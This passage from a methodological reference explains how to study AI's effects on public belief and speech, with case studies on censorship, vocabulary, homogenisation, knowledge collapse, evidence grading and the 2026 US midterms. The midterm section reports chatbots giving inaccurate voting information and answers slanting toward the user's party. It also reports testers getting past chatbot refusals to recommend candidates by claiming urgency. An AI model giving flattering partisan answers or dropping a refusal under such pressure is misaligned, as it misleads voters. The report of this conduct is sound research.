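Researchers can also group people by their ties to a source and track each group over time. On March 2, 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned Russia Today (RT) and Sputnik, two Russian state-backed media outlets. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026) studied 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 people. They compared five EU countries with Britain and Switzerland, where both outlets were still available on Twitter, and used a language model to label each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian.

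They classed a user as connected if, before the ban, the user had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had. About 6% of users qualified. The main estimate is a triple difference:

effect = (change among connected EU users − change among unconnected EU users) − (the same difference outside the EU)

This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all EU users equally, such as the arrival of Ukrainian refugees, and anything that influenced connected users equally everywhere. Connected EU users posted 21.7% fewer pro-Russian tweets than expected (95% range: about 10% to 32%), or roughly one fewer every nine days. Without an adjustment for users' earlier views of Russia, the estimated fall is 13.8%.

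The triple difference also subtracts any effect the ban had on unconnected EU users, so it can't give the total effect on public discussion. To estimate that total, Caesmann and colleagues compared all EU users with all users outside the EU and found a fall of 13.6%. Tweets that never named the outlets fell by almost as much, and people who had often posted pro-Russian material cut their output by 14.5% instead of posting more to make up for the ban. The ban therefore seems to have affected people well beyond the outlets' audience. But this broader comparison also includes any other change in European opinion during those two weeks.

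The ban also had some effect on the comparison group. Mentions of RT and Sputnik outside the EU rose by about a third after the ban, perhaps partly because the outlets focused more on markets where they could still operate. If that encouraged more pro-Russian tweets in Britain and Switzerland, the estimates exaggerate the fall in the EU. Leaving out users who had communicated across the EU's border made little difference to the estimates.

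The study measured what people posted, which may have changed more than what they believed. Some users may have kept quiet because they expected stricter moderation, or moved to another platform. The data cover only two weeks after the ban, because Britain also banned the outlets on March 18.

A similar study of AI could follow people when a country loses access to a chatbot and group non-users by how many of their friends had used it. If the non-users with many such friends changed most, that would be evidence that the chatbot's effects spread to them through conversation.

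### AI's favourite words in human speech

Some of the best evidence of an effect on a whole population concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "meticulous". A chatbot may have written an essay that contains these words, so unscripted conversation, where people choose their own words, is a better place to check whether people's vocabulary has changed.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since extended their study to 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes recorded up to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose popularity had changed in the same way before ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, "delve" appeared in 44% more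 science and technology episodes than expected (95% range: 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

Two placebo tests support a causal reading. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the control words, only about 1% diverged as sharply as "delve". When they pretended that ChatGPT had launched on earlier dates, the words it uses unusually often did not rise on average. The effect on the wider public is less certain, since "delve" rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and fell by 7% in sports podcasts.

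In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern. This shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words within minutes, but the experiment did not test whether they keep them for months.

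A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar but weaker pattern when it compared 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while synonyms hardly changed. Only five of the 20 rose significantly, and two ("crucial" and "realm") fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues left open whether AI was the cause. Synonyms are also a risky comparison group, because a speaker who says "delve" instead of "explore" raises one count and lowers the other. Yakura and colleagues excluded the closest synonyms for this reason.

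These studies are good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk, but they do not measure beliefs. Yakura and colleagues also simulated a network in which a word spreads from one very well-connected speaker to people who have never met that speaker. The simulation explains how a chatbot could influence non-users, but the podcast data can't show how many of the speakers used ChatGPT themselves.

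### Whether writing and ideas are becoming more alike

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with AI. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before Australians did. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this gap for a difference-in-differences study, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The tool made the typical petition 49% longer and increased the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Raters thought the newer petitions were better written, but the share that attracted a comment within 30 days did not improve (the estimated change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −6.4 to +1.3).

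Because the study measured all petitions in each country, the result includes any spillovers between writers. The causal design is fairly strong, but the measure of similarity is doubtful. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that some embeddings also become more alike simply because texts get longer.

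Liu and Shu tested whether comment length could explain Liu's earlier finding that comments by conservatives on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stayed about the same length. The measure showed growing variety while comments were shrinking. When they stopped shrinking, the measured variety stopped growing, which looked like an effect of AI. In a placebo test, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and this reproduced 81% of the original result.

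Liu and Shu list the petition study among those at risk. The tool may have made petitions longer, and the extra length may have made them look more alike. With one of the three embedding programs Liu and Shu tested, lengthening comments from 10 to 150 words raised similarity by 0.16, nearly three times the rise among petitions. With another, length had little effect on similarity. They did not test the program that Corpus and colleagues used, so the petition result could still be right. Comparing only petitions of similar length would help show whether it is.

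Randomised experiments avoid much of this trouble. In one by Doshi and Hauser, which Liu and Shu reanalysed, people who received a story idea from AI wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who received none, and the difference remained with all three programs. But an experiment on a group of writers who all take ideas from the same model can't show how varied a country's fiction has become.

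Similar wording also doesn't imply similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, and by May 2026, 92% of those that set one used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch found that the programs' wording had become more alike since ChatGPT's release, but found no significant narrowing in how they solved the problem.

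The second finding is weaker than it sounds. By mid-2026, the change in trend amounted to a fall of about 9% in the typical difference in wording between two programs. For differences in approach, the estimate is a fall of about 5%, with a 95% range from a 16% fall to a 5% rise. These data can't rule out that approaches narrowed as much as wording did, although another of Burtch's measures, a count of the distinct directions solutions take, showed no narrowing. The study also has no comparison group without AI.

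Evidence from ordinary writing is consistent with Burtch's. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. There is now fairly good evidence that AI makes wording more alike, but much weaker evidence that it narrows what a public thinks.

### Models of knowledge erosion

The most alarming claim about a whole public comes from a theoretical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. If an AI system supplies the answer for that patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors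 miss what they would have learned from it. As general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding, so people put in even less.

In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear if people cut their effort sharply when AI helps them and the AI's advice is accurate enough. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

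Every individual decision may improve at first, because people reduce their effort only when the advice is good enough to replace it. A trial that found better decisions among AI users would therefore be consistent both with the model and with no collapse at all. The declines in activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia also fit the model, but they don't measure any loss of general knowledge.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on how strongly people cut their effort, a condition that summaries often leave out. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations don't overlap. Real societies include older people who pass on what they know and people who enjoy learning even when they don't need to. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that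 some general knowledge survives if AI can produce part of it without human effort.

Other models give different results. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people can end up worse off than before AI, and one by Collins and colleagues in which people avoid the trap by relearning things for themselves when the AI's answer fails. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), the same equations produce several kinds of growth or decline, depending on the numbers a researcher puts in. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing many specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one subject.

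These papers show that erosion is possible and which quantities matter. To find out whether it is happening, researchers would have to measure how much less effort people make when they have AI, and how much of the lost effort used to benefit others. The student trial at Middlebury College is a small piece of evidence against a sharp loss of learning, since students allowed to use AI knew more a week later, but it didn't measure what they contributed to anyone else's knowledge.

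### Slow effects and early measurements

Erosion of this kind would be hard to see in a short study. Suppose a society has 100 units of knowledge about a subject, loses 10% of them each year as facts go out of date and experts retire, and adds 10 units a year. The total stays at 100. If AI then cuts the yearly additions to 5, the total will slowly fall toward 50.

| Time after the change | Stock of knowledge |
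|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 99.2 |
| 1 year | 95 |
| 5 years | 80 |
| 20 years | 56 |

An eight-week study would have to detect a loss of less than 1%, even though half of everything known about the subject will eventually be lost. Institutions often change even more slowly. A newspaper that loses readers may lay off reporters only after several bad years, and a medical school that changes how it teaches diagnosis will take decades to affect most working doctors.

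Censorship is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it over very short and very long periods. The study of the EU's ban covers two weeks. Caesmann and colleagues also cite research on the Catholic Church's censorship during the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism. This censorship limited the spread of Protestant ideas, but also slowed the spread of other knowledge and held back economic growth. A study of its first two weeks could not have detected the last two effects.

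A long series can also show that an effect has reversed. By early 2026, after the earlier rise of 44%, "delve" was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control predicted. The word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. A study that ended in mid-2024 would have missed this change.

Researchers can't collect a baseline after a system has spread. Anderson and colleagues point out that nobody can now assume that a person wrote a given text, so new writing is no longer a clean record of human language. Old records help only if the measurement method stays the same. Yakura and colleagues noticed an unnatural jump in "um" in YouTube's transcripts from around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software. They transcribed all the podcasts they were studying again with a single program.

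To help researchers study a rollout, a monthly quiz panel in several countries should start before the next major system arrives. Researchers could ask panel members where they learned what they know and whether they or their friends use AI. They would also need to keep their own copies of the data. Caesmann and colleagues could not extend their Twitter records after the company ended free access for academics in February 2023.

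## Grading the evidence and wording the conclusion

To judge how an AI system affected public belief, researchers have to combine studies of different systems, people and outcomes, and decide how strongly to word the conclusion. Medical researchers have had methods for this since the 1960s. These methods need some changes for AI, because companies change chatbots far more often than drug makers change drugs, and because a chatbot can affect people who never use it.

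### Hill's nine considerations

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody could randomly assign people to smoke. Hill (1965) wrote in *The environment and disease* that the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the illness occurs. He suggested nine things to consider before answering yes. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots cause a false belief.

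| Consideration | What to ask | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the belief much more common among users? | Confounding can produce a large gap, and a small real effect can matter across a whole country |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Studies with the same fault will also agree |
| Specificity | Do users differ on this belief but not on unrelated ones? | People ask chatbots about everything, so a real effect may be broad |
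| Temporality | Did they use the chatbot before they held the belief? | A confounder could still explain both |
| Gradient | Do heavier users believe it more? | Heavier users may have been different from the start |
| Plausibility | Is there a likely mechanism? | It is easy to think of one for an effect in either direction |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what is already known? | Little is settled yet |
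| Experiment | Does belief change when somebody changes access? | Few trials of ordinary chatbot use have measured beliefs |
| Analogy | Did a similar technology have a similar effect? | Historians still dispute the effects of printing |

Hill did not mean these as a checklist with a pass mark. Thomley's *Bradford Hill Criteria* reproduces his warning that "no formal tests of significance" can answer such questions. Significance tests assess only whether chance could explain a result. In Zhao's regressions, distance from almost any place "predicted" Protestantism with high statistical significance, but the results were mostly meaningless.

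Of Bradford Hill's nine criteria for causation, experiment is the most useful for studying AI and analogy the least. Specificity is more useful than it looks, because it suggests checking a placebo outcome, which is something the chatbot should not have changed. If frequent chatbot users are more likely than other people to believe a vaccine myth, a researcher can ask both groups about an old superstition that people rarely discuss with chatbots. If the frequent users are also more likely to believe the superstition, by a similar margin, they were probably more credulous to begin with.

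### GRADE, pre-registration and guidelines for AI studies

Many medical organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or indirect, or if researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies, for example if the effect is very large.

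Indirectness, the most useful of these ideas here, means that the studies tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the claim. The trials in which chatbots argued for presidential candidates are strong evidence that such a conversation changes what people tell a survey, but they may deserve only a low rating as evidence that ordinary chatbots change votes. A reviewer would lower the rating for that second claim at least once because the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, and again because nobody measured votes.

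GRADE's starting points suit this subject less well. A study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT and a poll comparing chatbot users with non-users would normally both start at low certainty, although the ban gives a much better comparison. GRADE allows a higher start when reviewers use a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies, and they should use that option for natural experiments. GRADE also has no rating for the age of evidence, although results about chatbots go out of date much faster than results about drugs.

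In pre-registration, researchers publish their hypotheses, the outcomes they will measure and their planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked. Velez and colleagues registered their eight-week trial of a chatbot that quietly argued about basic income, and they label the analyses they thought of later. The hypothetical vote on basic income is one of these, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

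Registration also makes changes of plan visible, but it doesn't prevent them. Velez and colleagues changed their service after five weeks because only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had encountered the subject. At that rate, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach the final share of 60%. The trial therefore gives a generous estimate of how often a chatbot that persuades subtly would get a chance to do so.

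Registration works less well for natural experiments, because the data often exist before anyone thinks of the study, and nobody can prove that a researcher hadn't looked at them before registering. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering their plans before a company's next rollout.

Medical journals have also published guidelines for studies of AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers clinical trials of AI systems, and CHART, from 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both require researchers to report which version they tested, a detail that many studies of public opinion still leave vague. But these guidelines cover what to report, not how strong a conclusion the results support. There is no widely used standard for grading evidence that a medium changed what the public believes.

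### Five levels of claim

This reference proposes the five levels below, which are not an established standard. Each level lists the minimum evidence required and the wording that evidence permits. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The system says it | An audit that records the version, date, settings and exact questions, and repeats each question | "In October, chatbot X answered 10% of these questions wrongly" |
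| Exposure | People encounter it | Usage records, or a survey of a random sample, that show how many people received such answers | "About 2% of adults received an answer like this" |
| Trial effect | It changes individuals in a trial | Random assignment and a stated comparator | "One conversation with X lowered belief by 5 points compared with a web search" |
| Everyday effect | It changes people in ordinary use | Randomised access, or a natural experiment that passes its checks, with belief itself as an outcome | "Two months of access to X lowered belief by 2 points among people who used it" |
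| Public effect | It changes the public after spillovers | A comparison of whole communities or countries that includes non-users | "X lowered belief in the country by about 1 point" |

Trial effects and everyday effects often differ in who chooses the topic. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid its participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot service. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some and gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is several times the effect of the eight weeks of quiet persuasion, although participants were only in their third week with the service. It counts as a trial effect because the researchers chose the topic.

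A researcher does not have to gather evidence for the levels in order. For example, the podcast studies of "delve" are evidence of a public effect on vocabulary, although nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT. But evidence for one level can't replace evidence for another.

Each level also has typical rival explanations, and a study should test them before anyone uses the wording in the table above.

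| Level | Typical rival explanations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The researchers picked unusual questions or marked good answers as wrong | Weight questions by how often people ask them; have an outsider mark a sample |
| Exposure | People misremember or misunderstand the survey question | Compare answers with browsing records; ask about a chatbot that doesn't exist |
| Trial effect | People say what the researcher wants, or any conversation would have had the effect | Add a control conversation; test a placebo outcome |
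| Everyday effect | Users differed from non-users, or different people dropped out of each group | Compare earlier trends; calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be |
| Public effect | Something else happened at the same time | Test false dates and unaffected places; compare non-users who know many users with those who know few |

At every level except exposure, researchers should also repeat the main comparison on a current model. When researchers asked four new models to argue for conspiracy theories, one had the opposite effect from the other three. If nobody has repeated a study, the conclusion should include the model's name and the year.

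### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder that they did not measure, but they can calculate whether one could explain the result. Suppose that 30% of frequent chatbot users believe a vaccine myth, compared with 20% of other people. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect at all, and that the real cause is distrust of doctors, which raises belief in the myth from 10% to 40%. If 60% of frequent users distrust doctors, compared with 30% of others, the expected figures are:

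frequent users: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

other people: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

Distrust alone would therefore produce nearly the whole gap if the invented figures for distrust are realistic. A pollster could check this by asking one more question.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding reduced this kind of sensitivity analysis to a single number, the E-value. If the belief is R times as common among users, then

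E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Here R is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so E is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A confounder linked equally strongly to chatbot use and to the belief could explain the whole gap only if each link were a factor of at least 2.4. A weaker link to one can be enough if the other link is stronger, as in the example, where the factors are 2 and 4. The E-value does not show whether such a confounder exists. It is most reassuring when it is much larger than the links for every factor the researchers measured.

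### Results that find no effect

"The study found no effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. A report of a null result should therefore state the smallest effect the study could have reliably detected. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, this is about 2.8 times the standard error, because 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. The table applies this to the eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

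| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude in the final survey | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Attitude in each weekly survey | −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations | 0.017 to 0.020 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 1.36 | 3.8 |

The attitude measurements are precise enough to justify the title's "little effect", but the hypothetical vote is a weaker null result. If the chatbot had moved the vote by 2 points, enough to decide many elections, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about two times in three. The 95% range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the right wording is that the chatbot moved the vote by less than about 4 points over eight weeks, if at all.

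### Meta's 2020 election studies

A company can change what people see on its platform while a study is running. The best-known example is a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the published text. Meta did not pay them, but its staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

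Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published one of the experiments in *Science* in 2023. It included more than 20,000 users on each platform. For three months, some saw posts in chronological order, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from misinformation, or at least doing no harm.

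In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during part of the study. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, and they reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. As an invented example, suppose that untrustworthy sources make up 3% of a chronological feed, 4% of the usual algorithmic feed and 2% of the emergency version. A trial run during the emergency would show the algorithm reducing such material by a third, although the usual algorithm increases it by a third.

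Guess and colleagues replied that their results stood for the period they had studied, and that their paper had warned that the effects might differ in other circumstances. They were right that the estimate stood for that period. But when a comparator changes during a trial, researchers should report the change in the main description of the result, because few readers will apply a general warning to a specific change they have never heard of. The criticism also weakens the finding about attitudes, though less directly, since an algorithm that was showing people less misinformation than usual had less opportunity to change their attitudes.

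A study of a chatbot should record what each group's system produced throughout the trial, for example by sending both systems the same test questions every day. It should also state who paid for the work, who could see the raw data and who could have stopped publication.

### What EU law lets researchers see

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers get data without relying on a company's goodwill. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Under detailed rules in force since October 29, 2025, researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order a company to hand over internal data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. The data can include results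 from a company's randomised tests of new features, which would be especially useful for measuring effects.

Google Search is on the list, so the rules should cover AI Overviews. They may also cover a chatbot built into a listed platform, such as Grok on X. They cover a separate chatbot only if the Commission lists it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But listing that feature might not cover conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web. The law also gives researchers no right to run new experiments.

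Researchers can study an AI system without the company's help by asking users to donate their data. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how a Princeton team did this just before the American midterm elections. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, and a browser extension put the team's questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account. The answers were realistic, but they came only from people willing to install the extension.

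### Grading a claim about the 2026 midterms

After every election with a new technology, people make claims like "Chatbots changed votes in the 2026 US midterm elections." Judging this claim requires a comparison with the same election without chatbots, in which voters used whatever they would have used instead. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the political scientist Yamil Velez also asked "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but chatbots were becoming more accurate.

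There is plenty of evidence that chatbots gave wrong answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit of seven AI systems that Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. In October, 13.9% of the systems' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong on about a third of these questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. If each system answered equally often, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than Claude, so the typical error rate for voters was probably lower than 13.9%.

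Anthropic objected that the auditors had accessed Claude for part of the audit through an interface for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that they had compared the two routes and found similar answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The systems also changed during the campaign, citing social media much less in October than before, so the audit's average may not describe any particular week.

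*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a higher figure. In a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, basic information was wrong at rates of up to 48%. That is the worst result in the review, so it can't be compared with an average.

The evidence of partisan answers is more mixed. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a NewsGuard audit in which 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan websites that pose as local newspapers. NewsGuard based its questions on stories those sites had covered, so the figure doesn't apply to election questions in general. Gardner's audit found that partisan outlets received only 8.3% of citations, even on questions about attacks on candidates. The two figures don't contradict each other, because NewsGuard's is a share of answers and Gardner's is a share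 of citations. An average answer in Gardner's audit had about ten citations. If each had an 8.3% chance of being partisan, 58% of answers would contain at least one.

NPR reporters asked five chatbots to list candidates who matched a voter's preferences. All five refused at first, but four eventually gave a list. Bot Mutiny reports that the testers got round most refusals by saying they were in a hurry. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, presented the result as chatbots recommending candidates. In the Princeton audit, where nobody pressed for an answer, ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice.

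The Princeton team found that, with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on, answers slanted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Algorithms+Elections Project calls the analysis preliminary. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team studying the same subject also thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If the slant is real, it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of its effect on the election result would cancel out.

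**Exposure.** *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives Van Green's figures for October. Of the 8%, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate and 40% wanted practical information such as where to vote, so each group is about 3% of all adults (0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032). If everyone in the second group asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 0.2% of adults, or roughly half a million people, would have received a misleading answer about how to vote, though nobody has counted how many acted on one.

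Other figures for use are hard to reconcile with these. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey in which 40% of adults had used AI for election information. Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September. The share of conversations can be tiny even if many people ask once, because each person has many conversations about other things. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure. Some voters may have encountered AI without looking for it, since campaigns experimented with AI-written text messages, sometimes to persuade people (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

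Some people did rely heavily on a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who went through his whole ballot with ChatGPT in an hours-long conversation. Others used chatbots for minor offices that newspapers hardly cover, where voters have fewer other sources and may be easier to influence. Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted in the article, suggested that people could become more confident in the way they already leaned without learning much. Such a change might affect turnout more than their choice of candidate.

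**Effects.** The evidence is much thinner from here on.

| Level | Closest evidence | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial effect | Chatbots told to argue for a candidate changed stated voting intentions in 2024 and 2025 | Partly: it shows that chatbots can do this, but in other elections and under instructions to persuade |
| Everyday effect | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion among registered voters in three states, ending just before October | No: the subject was basic income, everyone had a chatbot, and nobody measured votes |
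| Public effect | None | No |

To fill the gap, researchers would have had to randomize thousands of voters' access to ordinary chatbots some weeks before the election. American states keep public records of who voted, so the effect on turnout would be fairly easy to measure. Ballots are secret, so researchers would have to ask people whom they voted for. Dimock (2026) warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents and AI-simulated surveys were making election polls harder to trust. Companies' records of who received which answers would also help, but the EU's access rules don't cover research on American elections.

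Even without such a trial, we can calculate how large the effect on users would have to be. Suppose voters sought a chatbot's suggestions at the same rate as other adults, about 3.2%. To raise a candidate's share of the vote by half a percentage point, a net 16% of them (0.5 ÷ 3.2) would have had to switch to that candidate. In the 2024 American trial, a chatbot that openly argued for Harris raised her share among participants by only 2.1 points. A half-point shift is therefore unlikely unless chatbots also influenced many people who did not ask for suggestions.

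The claim that chatbots changed votes is probably true if taken literally. About 3% of American adults, more than eight million people, asked chatbots for help in choosing how to vote, and it would be surprising if none of them voted differently as a result. But most people will take the claim to mean that chatbots changed enough votes to matter, and there is no evidence of that. The strongest defensible wording is "Millions of Americans asked chatbots for help in choosing how to vote in the 2026 midterms, and this probably changed some votes, but no published study has measured how many, or which party gained."
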